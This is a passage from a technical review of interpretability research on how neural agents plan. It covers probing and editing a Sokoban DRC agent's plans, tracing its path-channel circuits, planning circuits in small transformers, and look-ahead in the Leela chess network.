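These are selected examples, mostly from levels that Bush and colleagues built to make the plans easy to see. They also tried levels unlike any in training. The agent still formed routes when there were five or six boxes instead of four, and even when it was absent from the board and could not move anything. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another. But when the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan didn't change in two of the five examples they show. Bush and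 colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements.

Taufeeque and colleagues are more doubtful that the agent searches. They count an algorithm as search only if it considers many plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best. Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both studies, had earlier hypothesised that the network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for both. They sometimes saw one plan replace another, but found no plans held at the same time and no values that might decide between them. A probe could predict the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly from the whole board, but they think the probe was probably just counting the squares the agent would step on. They judged that the probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search, although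 the agent's behaviour suggested search more strongly.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since an agent could repeatedly repair a single plan without ever comparing two complete ones. The difference still matters for reading plans, because if the agent keeps only one plan at a time, an observer can see what it currently intends but not the alternatives it might switch to.

### Writing a different plan into the memory

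Bush and colleagues next tested whether the arrows affect what the agent does. A probe learns a list of 32 weights, w, for each of its five values. To make the agent represent a square as "left", for example, they added the weights for "left" to the numbers stored there:

g′ = g + w

They did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and in 200 where it could push a box along a short or long route. The agent normally takes the short option. They marked the squares on the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

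| Layer edited | Walking route, probe's vectors | Walking route, random vectors | Box route, probe's vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to keep the agent off it. Their success varied greatly from one set to another, but the probe's vectors did much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded map changed to match the edit, so the agent seems to have built a new plan around the arrow it was given. Without the "never" marks, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for walking routes than for box routes.

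A more demanding test used 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. Bush and colleagues added an arrow at the corridor entrance, representing a plan to walk in. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed, as though it had been given more time. Random damage is more likely to spoil an agent's play than improve it, so this result is stronger evidence that the arrows mean what the researchers took them to mean. But in the second layer, an arrow for pushing the box out of the way worked no better than a random vector.

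Taufeeque and colleagues tried to control their agent in ordinary levels as well. Adding a fixed multiple of the probe's weights made it move at random, so they calculated the smallest change that would raise the probe's output to a chosen level α. If h is the hidden state and p is the probe's list of weights, the edited state is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

This leaves the hidden state unchanged if the output is already high enough. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit based on it worked. The last column counts an edit as successful if at least one of several alternatives worked, such as one of the three directions a box was not going to take.

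| What the probe predicts | Best F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Even the box edits failed more than half the time on average. One reason is that the agent would not push a box against a wall if that would leave the box unable to reach a target. The best-case figure allows for such cases, but it also gives each edit several chances to succeed. The edits also wore off. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed an inefficient route for the four steps in which Taufeeque and colleagues edited its memory, then switched to a simpler one. If someone tries to stop a harmful plan by editing it only once, the agent will probably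 form it again.

Edits to the agent's walking route worked more than 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' study but 7.1% of the time in Taufeeque and colleagues', probably because the levels differed. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a choice between two paths to the same group of boxes, so changing the path did not interfere with its plans for the boxes. In ordinary levels, the agent has to stand in particular places to push the boxes as planned. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths to a single box, editing the walking route did determine which path the agent took. They concluded that the agent mainly follows its plans for the boxes and relies on its walking plan when the box plans leave the choice open.

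### When the agent learns to plan

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more readable plans also tended to gain more from thinking steps. This fits with the agent using the extra time to improve its plan, but many abilities develop early in training, so the plans could become more readable as the gain from thinking steps grows without one depending on the other. The edits are much better evidence that the agent uses the plan.

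Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent for two billion steps and found that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared in the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They suggest the agent may have learned better shortcuts for the medium levels. If so, a fully trained agent may handle familiar situations with less planning, much as a trained MuZero can play Atari games with very little search.

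### Pacing before a difficult move

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Circling gives the network more ticks before the agent has to commit to a push, although each step loses 0.1 points. They found 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five steps, and running the network for six steps before the agent's first move removed about 75% of these early cycles.

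They then replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps, so it had apparently been cycling to gain time to think. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary of the work from the research organisation FAR AI, compares the cycling to people pacing while they think.

The comparison may make the agent seem more deliberate than it is. A probe for detecting whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, and Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent whether it is pacing. The agent might circle because its plan keeps changing. In the level with two equally good paths, it took three steps right, then turned round and used the path on the left. Thinking steps would also remove this kind of indecision.

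Taufeeque and colleagues also compared DRC with a memoryless network, which almost never paced after similar training. They take this as a sign that training would have removed DRC's pacing if it were harmful enough. But a memoryless network would repeat a cycle forever, so training would have put much more pressure on it to stop pacing.

Whatever its cause, pacing makes the plan harder to read. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of their probes' training data because the plan was still forming. A warning would be most useful during those steps, since one careless push can make the level unsolvable, but the probes' readings would also be least reliable then.

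### Moving the plan to larger boards

A standard DRC can play only on boards of a fixed size, because the part that converts its memory into a move takes a fixed number of inputs. The layers below it apply the same weights at every square and could in principle run on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues used this difference to test whether they had understood how the agent chooses its next move.

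Taufeeque and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and found features for moving up, down, left and right. The layer stores 32 numbers, called channels, for each square. Four of these channels already represented the moves, more accurately than the autoencoder's features did. Probes for the moves worked about as well as the channels. The researchers then replaced the agent's output network with a rule that combines the probes' outputs across the board. The rule has seven adjustable numbers and matched the original network's move 83% of the time.

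The modified agent solved 59 of 480 levels (12%) that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. One level it solved needed 128 thinking steps. The success rate is low, but the researchers also struggled with the puzzle collections in which the agent solved nothing. The successes show that much of what the agent learned does not depend on board size, and that its memory contains the next move in a form simple enough for a person to write the final step by hand.

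### When the probe does the work

Even a very accurate probe may not have found a plan, because it might compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state. Suppose the memory at a square records that a box is there and that a target is immediately to its right. A probe could learn to output "right" from those two facts, even if the agent had not yet considered pushing the box.

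The raw-board baselines address part of this problem, but the comparison is not quite equal. DRC's layers have already mixed information from the rest of the board into the numbers the probe receives for each square, whereas the baseline receives only a small patch. When Bush and colleagues enlarged the patches to 7 × 7, the baseline improved considerably more than the hidden-state probes did, which suggests that some of the original difference came from the baseline's limited input.

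Another test is a control task, in which the researcher trains an identical probe to predict labels that the agent has no reason to represent. For example, she could assign a random direction to every possible 3 × 3 arrangement of walls, boxes and floor, use the same direction whenever that arrangement appears, and train the probe to predict these directions from the hidden state. If the scores are 0.80 on the random labels and 0.87 on the real ones, the success on the real labels means little, because the probe can learn almost any rule. If the score on the random labels is only 0.25, she can be more confident that the hidden state already contained the real labels in a usable form.

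Bush and colleagues did not use a control task. Their smallest probes had only 160 weights and would probably have done badly on one. But a control task mainly measures whether a probe can memorise arbitrary rules. A probe that detects a target to the right of a box follows a simple, sensible rule, so it could do badly on the control task and still be working out the plan itself instead of reading it from the agent's hidden state. A careful study would therefore use both a control task and a baseline.

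Neither test shows that the agent uses the information. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the next box predicted the future fairly well but gave them almost no control over the agent. In a version of DRC with nine layers and one tick, Bush and colleagues' probes for box routes were somewhat more accurate in the eighth layer than in the sixth, but edits to the sixth layer worked much better. The eighth layer may just carry a copy of a decision the agent has already made.

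Interventions can separate these cases, but they also need comparisons, such as the random vectors. The edit must be large enough to have an effect without putting the network into a state that would never occur in normal play. Bush and colleagues found that success fell when edits were too small or too large. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information, unless the researcher has tried several sizes and places.

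### Plans the experimenter did not think of

Both studies began with a list of things the agent might represent. This worked well in Sokoban, where the main difficulty is obviously deciding where to push the boxes. Researchers can also use the method to reject a guess, as Bush and colleagues did when they tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. But the method cannot find concepts that researchers did not think to test for.

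A successful edit doesn't prove that the experimenter's concept is exactly the one the agent uses. The vector for "the agent will push a box right from here" might instead represent "pushing right from here would be a good idea". Both concepts would usually produce the same arrows and respond to edits in the same way. They would differ when the agent represented a push as good but was not going to make it, and an observer relying on the arrows would then wrongly expect the push.

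The problem became more obvious in Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC to play it and looked for the agent approach direction, but found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in its next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a nearby goal, such as a pill that lets the agent eat ghosts, and the distance to that goal varied. Bush and colleagues concluded that the 16-step concepts were "mere correlates" of whatever the agent used to plan. If they had stopped after the first probe failed, they might have decided that the agent didn't plan.

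The probes also depend on Bush and colleagues' assumptions that a weighted sum could recover the plan and that each part of it would be stored at the corresponding square. The researchers found similar plans in a 24-block network without memory, where the routes develop from one layer to the next, but that network also keeps the layout of the board. An agent that controls a robot arm may have no such layout, and its designers may not know what would correspond to a box route.

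Researchers can rely less on such guesses by examining the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this for a Sokoban agent and identified the channels that store its future moves, along with weights that connect them.

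## Tracing the planning circuit in the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues applied circuits-style analysis to a small network, the DRC agent they had earlier studied with probes. They could read the agent's planned moves directly from individual channels of its memory, and they traced in the weights much of the process that puts them there. They believe this is the most detailed account so far of a network of this complexity, but it still has gaps.

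### Finding the path channels

The network has three layers of 32 channels each, for a total of 96, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers examined every channel by hand and sorted the channels into groups.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
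| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will step off this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more of these directions |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent is about to move in the channel's direction |
| Next move, across the board | 4 | The same, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | There is a target here, or in some channels a box or the agent |
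| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Their activations represent future moves, so a "push right" channel can be active at an empty square that no box will reach for another ten moves. In some channels, strongly negative activations represent these moves. Many channels are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which the researchers had to correct for.

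Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the period from about ten to fifty moves ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. If one box will cross a square moving right and another will later cross it moving down, a long-term "push down" channel stores the second push until the first is over. The second push then passes to a short-term channel. Someone who read only the short-term channels would not see the second push until then.

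Labelling channels by eye makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there, so the researchers checked the labels in several ways. In one check, they predicted each channel's values from the current board and the moves the agent later made. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real values. The correlation was only 21% when they used the current board alone, so these channels contain much more than a description of the current position.

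They also erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute the channels' values from a single observation. The channels could then still respond to the board but not carry a plan from one move to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

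Finally, they edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent choose a different move, again counting an edit as successful if at least one alternative worked.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
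| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, for comparison | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, for comparison | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels hold only the next move and editing them is close to editing the network's output. The box-movement channels are more relevant, but they beat the box probe by less than four points, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement is much larger for the agent's own route. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that some of the probes' weight fell on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This may well explain the agent probe's poor score, but the box probe was evidently close to correct already.

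### A three-push plan

Plans get into these channels through kernels, the 3 × 3 grids of weights that the network uses to update each square from its neighbours. If the kernel that connects a "push right" channel to itself has a large weight on the left-hand neighbour, every activation spreads one square to the right each time the network applies the kernel.

A push to the right also moves a box one square to the right, so the kernel encodes the effect of the move. The researchers call such weights plan extension kernels and describe them as part of a learned transition model. DRC seems to have learned part of a world model even though it was trained without one.

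In an example corridor with cells numbered from left to right, the agent is in cell 1, a box is in cell 2 and the target is in cell 5. In this simplified version, the network first puts a 1 in the "push right" channel at the box's cell. At each update, it keeps that mark and copies every cell's value to the next cell on the right, up to a maximum of 1. The target contributes −1 at its own cell, which cancels the value copied there.

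| Update | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Cells 2, 3 and 4 now hold a three-push plan that moves the box from 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. Cell 5 has to stay at zero because a fourth push would move the box off the target. An observer can read the whole plan from the channel before the agent moves. After the first push, new signals from the changed board cancel the mark at cell 2, and the marks at cells 3 and 4 remain.

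The real network works the same way but has more parts. Its encoder, which processes the picture of the board, places the first marks near the boxes, the agent and the targets. The encoder is linear, so the researchers could combine its weights into a single 9 × 9 filter for each channel and see which objects activate that channel. Marks near a target spread backwards through a second set of kernels. In the corridor, a mark at cell 4 that spread back to cell 3 would complete the plan after one update instead of two. The weights now show the mechanism behind this two-way growth, which Bush and colleagues had inferred from the order in which their decoded arrows appeared.

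Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the network's routes tend to continue straight and turn mainly when necessary.

The example kernel is tidier than most real ones. The clean pattern appears when the researchers average over many kernels. In the individual kernels they show for pushing a box down, the pattern is recognisable in many but absent from most, often because it is shifted or spread over an extra square or two. "Copy one cell onward" therefore describes the kernels' combined effect better than what each one does.

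The agent must stand behind a box to push it, so the network also has to turn its plan for the boxes into a plan for the agent. One "agent moves down" channel copies a "push box down" channel, shifted one square up to where the agent will stand. The agent-movement channels then use their own extension kernels to fill in the walks between pushes. The next-move channels pick out the direction stored at the agent's current square and copy it across the board, and the output layers turn it into an action.

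### Blocked paths and rival paths

Walls put negative values into the path channels, which stops a route from growing into a wall. The kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so a wall can also undo a route that leads to it.

Suppose a wall fills cell 4 of the corridor. Kernels here run in both directions, so a cell's new value is its starting mark plus the old values of its two neighbours. The box in cell 2 has a starting mark of 0.5, the wall stays at −1, and the agent's cell stays at 0. At the first update, cell 3 falls from 0 to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Cell 2 then falls from 0.5 to 0 at the second update and to −0.5 at the fourth. If a "push down" channel holds 0.3 at cell 2, it exceeds "push right" from the second update, and the plan changes from pushing right to pushing down before the agent has touched the box.

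Taufeeque and colleagues traced the network's planning in a 20 × 20 level. The network extended a route backwards from the target. At a junction, the route continued straight, then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values spread back to the junction, and the network switched to the other branch. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall.

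They then looked across 512 levels for moments when a planned step lost more than half its activation beside a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as settling conflicts between routes and preventing pushes that would make the level unsolvable. This is plausible, but they did not separate out those cases, so the evidence for backtracking is stronger for distant moves than for those about to be made.

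Conflicts arise when two routes are open. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small initial lead can decide the direction. Suppose "right" has a value of 0.60, "down" has 0.50, and each loses half of the other's value at every update. They become 0.35 and 0.20, then about 0.25 and 0.03, and "down" reaches zero at the next update. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a push that belongs to a later stage of the plan can survive it.

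The researchers tested this in a level with two equally good routes to the target, one going right then down and the other down then right. Both appeared in the channels at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

These findings revise part of the group's 2024 conclusion that the agent showed no sign of holding two plans at once or of using values to choose between them. The agent can hold rival routes for a short time, and the strength of their activations works somewhat like a value. An observer who reads the channels early enough can therefore see the alternatives as well as the route the agent favours.

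The strength does not measure a route's value in the game, where each step loses points and a shorter route should therefore be worth more. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. In ordinary play the agent usually takes short routes because they connect first, so an observer could easily conclude that it was comparing their lengths.

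The researchers also call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They note that its goal differs slightly, and harmlessly, from what training rewarded. The label is open to dispute because the "goal" they found is little more than positive marks beside targets and negative ones at obstacles, but the finding about path length doesn't depend on the label.

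### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most visible gap, and the researchers' notes on several of the labelled ones end in question marks. Erasing the stored contents of the non-path channels, which include the unlabelled ones, reduced the number of levels the agent solved by a tenth, so something in that group matters.

Two gaps in the account of the agent's behaviour are more serious for forecasting it. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers can't say how or when it decides to switch boxes, so the channels may show every box's route without showing which box the agent will push next. Tiny changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no reason that the researchers could identify.

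They also simplified the network by leaving the cell state out of most of the analysis. The cell state is a second store of numbers that each layer carries from one move to the next. Replacing its contents with their averages at the start of every move lowered performance by 21%, so the simplified account does not cover everything the agent does.

The detailed analysis covers one trained network. The researchers also examined four others that differed only in their random starting point, using an automatic method that labelled channels by how well each one predicted later moves. On the original network, this method recovered the hand-labelled movement channels with an F1 of 73.7%. It found path channels in all four new networks, and their kernels showed similar extension patterns. Most of these networks also showed clear competition between directions. This is good evidence that DRC tends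 to learn the same method in Sokoban, but it doesn't tell us about other designs or games.

### What the weights add to a probe

Reading channels directly avoids the risk that a trained probe computes the plan itself. The researchers still had to recognise what each channel meant, which they did by comparing it with what the agent did later. They would have left a channel unlabelled if it stored something they had no concept for.

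The larger advantage is that the weights stay the same in every level. A kernel that copies "push right" one square onward does so on any board, so a researcher can predict how the agent will behave in new levels. The test with the two half-finished routes checked a prediction of this kind. Someone who had only watched the agent play or read its plans with a probe would not expect it to prefer a 13-square route to a 7-square one.

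The same knowledge helped to explain and repair a failure. The agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could solve a simple zig-zag level up to 15 × 15 but no larger, and it could solve the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30. On a 40 × 40 version, the researchers saw the activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, before the two halves of the route could meet. They multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 × 40. (The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

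The repair worked less well when the researchers scaled only the kernels that belong to the path channels, even though those kernels should matter most according to their explanation. They knew roughly where to intervene, but part of the effect must come from connections outside the circuit they describe.

The fading is perhaps the most useful result for anyone monitoring an agent, because it gives a reason to distrust the readout for distant targets on large boards. Testing a probe only on 10 × 10 levels would not reveal the fading.

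### Planning circuits in small transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, do not usually have a memory laid out like a board, but researchers have found planning-like circuits in some very small transformers.

In an early attempt in 2023, researchers studied a decision transformer, which receives a requested reward along with its observation and predicts the action of an agent that would earn that reward. This one had a single layer with two attention heads and moved around a grid with obstacles. Switching off one head made it walk into obstacles when the requested reward was high. Switching off the other could make it enter the goal when the requested reward was negative and it should have stayed away. The work showed that researchers could trace an agent's behaviour to particular components. But this network probably had no plan to find, because it received information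 only about the present moment and mostly combined the requested reward with what was in front of it.

Two studies from 2026 look at problems that do require thinking ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for the path from a start point to an end point. In their main task, several separate paths leave the start and only one leads to the end. Only the first step is hard, since every later point has a single way out.

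Language models normally train by predicting the next token, the next item in the sequence. During training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can do well by following the one available link and never learn to choose the first step. With two paths of five points each, models trained this way stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. Models that also had to predict the token after next, a method called multi-token prediction, reached 100%. This method changes only the training, and the model still writes one token at a time when it answers.

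Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer network and paths of three points. In one example, the links are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the end point, 0, and the start point, 3. The answer is the path 3, 6, 0, and the hard part is finding the 6.

- In the first layer, the last position looks one place back and picks up the end point, 0. Elsewhere in the list, the 0 in "6→0" also looks one place back and picks up 6.
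- In the second layer, the last position, which now holds 0, looks for the other 0 in the list and takes the 6 stored there.

The researchers call this reverse reasoning because the network finds the middle of the path by starting at the end. They prove that a network of this size can implement the circuit under either kind of training, but that next-token training pushes the first layer away from it. Before training, the second layer averages over every position. The correct middle point is never in the second-to-last position, so next-token training weakens the first layer's attention to that position. The extra prediction strengthens it, because its correct answer is the end point, which is always in that position, and in this simplified design the extra output can read the first layer directly.

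The proof fixes some of the weights in advance and trains the layers one after the other. For a more realistic check, the researchers trained an eight-layer network with 25 million parameters on graphs with five paths. With next-token training, it solved 97% of the training problems but only 20% of new ones, the rate expected from guessing among five paths, and it attended mainly to the start point. With three-token prediction, it solved every problem and attended mainly to the end point. These average attention patterns are consistent with reverse reasoning, but the researchers did no interventions. They also did not trace how the larger network performs the several backward steps that a path of five points needs.

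Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, found a circuit that works forwards. Their four-layer model reasons without generating intermediate text. It feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, producing six hidden states in a row, and then answers. It receives statements such as "A is B" and must pick which of two candidates can be reached from a given starting point by chaining the statements together. In the version they studied most closely, the answer depends only on the six hidden states. They trained the model on chains of three to six links, and it also did well on chains of seven to twelve.

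To find out what the hidden states contain, the researchers built pairs of problems that differed in two statements at a chosen depth, so that the correct answer switched. They copied one hidden state from the second problem into the first. The further along the chain the difference was, the later the hidden state had to be to switch the answer. A search that spreads outwards from the starting point would produce this pattern. The search covers more than one link per step, since six hidden states are enough for a chain of twelve.

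Cheng and Zhang then removed components from the repeated part of the computation for as long as the answers stayed nearly the same, leaving 8 of 20. On problems not used for the pruning, the remaining circuit agreed with the full model 90.9% of the time. Agreement was 55.8% with a random set of eight components and 52.7% with the chosen eight removed, where chance is 50%. They did not prune the parts that read the problem and give the answer, so the full circuit includes more than these eight components.

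One attention head in the last layer does much of the retrieval. For a statement "A is B", it uses A as an address and B as the content stored there. When the current hidden state shows that the search has reached A, the head fetches B, and another component in the same layer helps write B into the next hidden state. The researchers established this by swapping either the first or the second half of a statement and tracking which of the head's inputs carried the effect.

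The circuit is closer to a search than to a plan. The hidden state seems to record everything the model can reach so far, including dead ends, and the model chooses only when other heads compare that record with the two candidates. An observer could use the hidden state to see which outcomes the model had discovered, but would have to read the comparison to learn which one it would pick.

A circuit found in one network may not exist in a similar one. Cheng and Zhang trained four more models with the same layers on the same problems. One learned from written proofs, and its written steps would have looked like a search to a reader, but it chose its first step partly by counting the links into and out of each point. It did well on chains of familiar length but worst of all on longer ones.

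### Why Sokoban was a convenient case

The path channels are easy to read largely because DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so a person can lay the plan over the level. The kernels are the same everywhere, so the researchers had to understand "push right" only once instead of separately for each of a hundred squares.

The rules of the game also make the circuit easier to trace. There are four moves, so a few channels for each direction can hold the whole plan. Each move shifts an object by one square, which is also as far as a 3 × 3 kernel can carry information in one application. By contrast, a car's steering angle can take any value, and the effect of turning the wheel depends on speed and road surface. Even if a driving network used something like an extension kernel, it would be much harder to recognise in the weights.

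Tracing the circuit was possible because the network has only 96 channels, few enough for people to inspect by hand. Several earlier studies had also shown that the agent planned and roughly what its plans looked like. The small transformers have no board-shaped memory, so researchers instead used problems in which they controlled every link and, in one case, a specially simplified network. The comparable technique for large language models is the attribution graph, which usually explains the response to one prompt at a time and therefore lacks the main advantage of reading weights.

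## Patching experiments on chess networks

Researchers designed the path-finding problems for small transformers to study planning, whereas the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, was built to win games. Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search similar to MuZero's, but its policy network can also play alone. The network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller version has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any search, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

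The policy network is therefore a useful test of whether a network can look ahead internally. It has no search tree, and unlike DRC it can't run extra steps of computation before choosing a move, so any look-ahead has to fit into its 15 layers. The network learned to imitate the searches of an earlier Leela. It may have learned to do some of what those searches did, or only to recognize moves that tend to look good. Chess puzzles help separate these possibilities because their best line of play is known, so researchers know what a plan should contain before they look for one.

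At every layer, Leela has a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the last layer's numbers for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network would also store future moves at the squares those moves involve, and tested this with activation patching in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

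### Puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which the best line has at least three moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. To find puzzles that are hard to solve by pattern recognition, they used a much weaker chess network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if:

- the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%;
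- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which means the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, remained. The results therefore apply to difficult positions that Leela gets right, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

Patching also needs a second, altered position. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece to an empty square. They kept variants that lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for that move. From these, they chose the variant that changed the weak network's output least. Such a change should matter mainly to a player who looks ahead.

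### A knight sacrifice, square by square

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered board differs from the original on h6.

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time from the altered board into the original. In an early layer, the largest effect was at h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it was at h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers it was at g6, where the network reads off its score for the knight move. Information from h6 seems to affect what the network computes about the rook on h4, which then affects its decision about the knight.

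The same sequence appeared across the whole dataset. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

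The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. One of their suggestions is that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the player's first move look any worse.

These results come mostly from puzzles that begin with a sacrifice. In 83% of the filtered puzzles (up from 47% before filtering), the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, so the evidence for look-ahead is strongest for sacrifices.

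### How information travels between moves

If the rook move on h4 helps Leela choose the knight move, something must carry information from h4 to g6, and attention heads do this. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares.

When the researchers patched one head at a time, head L12H12, in the twelfth layer, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight linked the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing it had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, however, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect.

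The h4 square might instead matter because the network has learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach an open square near the king. The network would then use h4 without computing what happens after the rook arrives.

An experiment on other heads makes this less likely. Leela has many heads whose weights follow the moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. The researchers left the link from h4 back to d4 intact, so the network could still consider the rook move itself. In 60% of the puzzles tested, all with lines longer than three moves, the log odds of the best move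 fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. The piece has not yet reached that square, so the network seems to be using these heads to work out what the piece would do there.

### Predicting the third move

Jenner and colleagues then trained a probe to identify the third move. For each square y, it compares the hidden state there with the hidden state at the landing square t of the first move:

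score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

The probe learns the matrices U and V, and c is a constant. The probe turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and a second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece comes from. L12H12 compares squares in much the same way when it computes its attention weights. After layer 12, the probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

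The figure is for forced lines that Leela solves, and would presumably be lower in positions with several reasonable replies. A random network is also a fairly weak baseline for a probe with about 49,000 weights, but the patching results make it much more plausible that Leela uses the information the probe decodes.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth move and the seventh, which is the player's own fourth turn. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh's had a small effect, and probes for the seventh move did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

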